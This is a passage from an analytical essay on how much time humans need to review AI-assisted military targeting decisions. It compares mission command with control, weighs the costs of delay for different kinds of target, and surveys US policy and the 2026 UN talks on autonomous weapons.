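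*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong model for increasingly autonomous machines, because it assumes that people manage them in detail. The paper starts from *mission command*, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and trusts her subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Her job is to set the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress.

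This describes the ship's defence quite well, because the officer makes the main decisions before the missile arrives. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the reasons for their orders. A lieutenant who is ordered to block a bridge and finds refugees crossing it can ask himself what his commander would want, whereas a machine's settings may not cover refugees. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

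Meaningful human command also does little to help the analyst. Her colonel could state his intent, set his rules and watch his monthly figures, and she would still have 20 seconds per target. The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to, since extended control deals best with induced scarcity and command with inherent scarcity. A force that invoked command to defend a deadline it had set itself would be using the wrong model.

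Calls to reintroduce friction into targeting resemble Amoroso and colleagues' proposal to slow down high-stakes decisions. The phrase "right for machine hesitation" could mean that software should stop when its output is uncertain or that people should be free to stop it. Having both safeguards would be sensible, because software can't stop for an error it doesn't detect and nobody can stop an attack without noticing it.

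### Whether the slower side loses

The main objection to slowing decisions down is that an enemy who doesn't will win. Amoroso and colleagues take this pressure seriously and write that competition turns "deliberation time itself" into a weapon. But delay matters much more for some targets than for others.

| Target | What a 30-minute delay may cost |
| --- | --- |
| A missile closing on a ship | The ship |
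| A rocket launcher on a truck | The chance to hit it before it fires or drives away |
| A bridge that enemy tanks will reach in an hour | Little, if the strike still arrives within the hour |
| An ammunition warehouse | Usually nothing |

Speed decides the outcome for the missile and often for the launcher. For the warehouse, a faster review mostly raises the number of strikes per day. With enough staff, a longer review delays each strike but need not reduce the daily total. Nine reviewers who each take 30 minutes per target can finish 18 an hour, or all 100 in less than six hours.

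More strikes also don't always do more damage to the enemy. Suppose a force has 50 missiles and 100 proposed targets, ten of which are wrong. If a 20-second check catches only two of the ten, the force wastes about four missiles. If a 30-minute check catches nine, it wastes at most one. When missiles are scarcer than targets, the more careful check lets the force hit more real targets.

Fixed targets are sometimes best destroyed all at once. Destroying an enemy's radars and command posts in the first hour may leave it unable to respond, while destroying them over a week gives it time to adapt. That is a good reason to strike quickly, but it does little to justify a quick review, because a force that chooses when to start a war can review those targets for months beforehand and then check again for recent changes.

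The objection is stronger for a country under surprise attack. Its staff may have to find hundreds of new targets while the enemy advances, with too few reviewers and no time to train more. Some soldiers and civilians would then die because checks took longer. The country could reasonably give the shortest reviews to tanks in open country and keep the longer ones for buildings in towns, where a mistake is likely to kill more civilians.

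### The rules in December 2026

American policy doesn't set a minimum time for judgement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't quantify them. Its time limit on attacks applies to how long a weapon may act, not how quickly a person must decide. The directive also doesn't cover systems that only give advice, and in a January 2026 memo the Pentagon pushed for faster adoption of AI.

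The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly urged the treaty's members to complete the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The December 2025 draft of those elements would have prohibited using such a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires, but it did not say how much time anyone must have to think. It said that states must have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law of war. In weaker terms, it said they should reduce automation bias and ensure that these weapons can be switched off "in a timely manner" or can disable themselves.

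The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's definition covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The post warns that this wording might also cover sensors or analysis software that merely could feed information to such a weapon. The definition would probably not cover software like Lavender when a person approves each strike and a pilot drops the bomb, so the 20-second approvals in Gaza seem to fall outside it.

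States understood the result differently, as shown in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group's chair said the report required human judgement and control and that people be able to understand a weapon's expected effects, but his summary didn't mention a minimum time for judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and deletions, while Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

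Those negotiations did not start at the review conference in Geneva in November. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Al-Monitor (2026) had reported in March that the United States, Russia and others opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night. By 3:30 in the morning both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to the United States and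 Russia.

The United States and China went no further at their summit in Shenzhen that month. China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a strike takes part in the decision, so even a written agreement might not have given her more time.

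A single minimum review time would be hard to write into any of these rules. A ship under attack cannot wait thirty minutes, and a seven-second minimum would be useless when the target is a warehouse. A more workable rule would require armed forces to record how long reviewers had for each target and to justify giving them less time than the target allowed. Inspectors could then compare a unit's review times with the number of errors found later, and they would know which officer had set the deadline.
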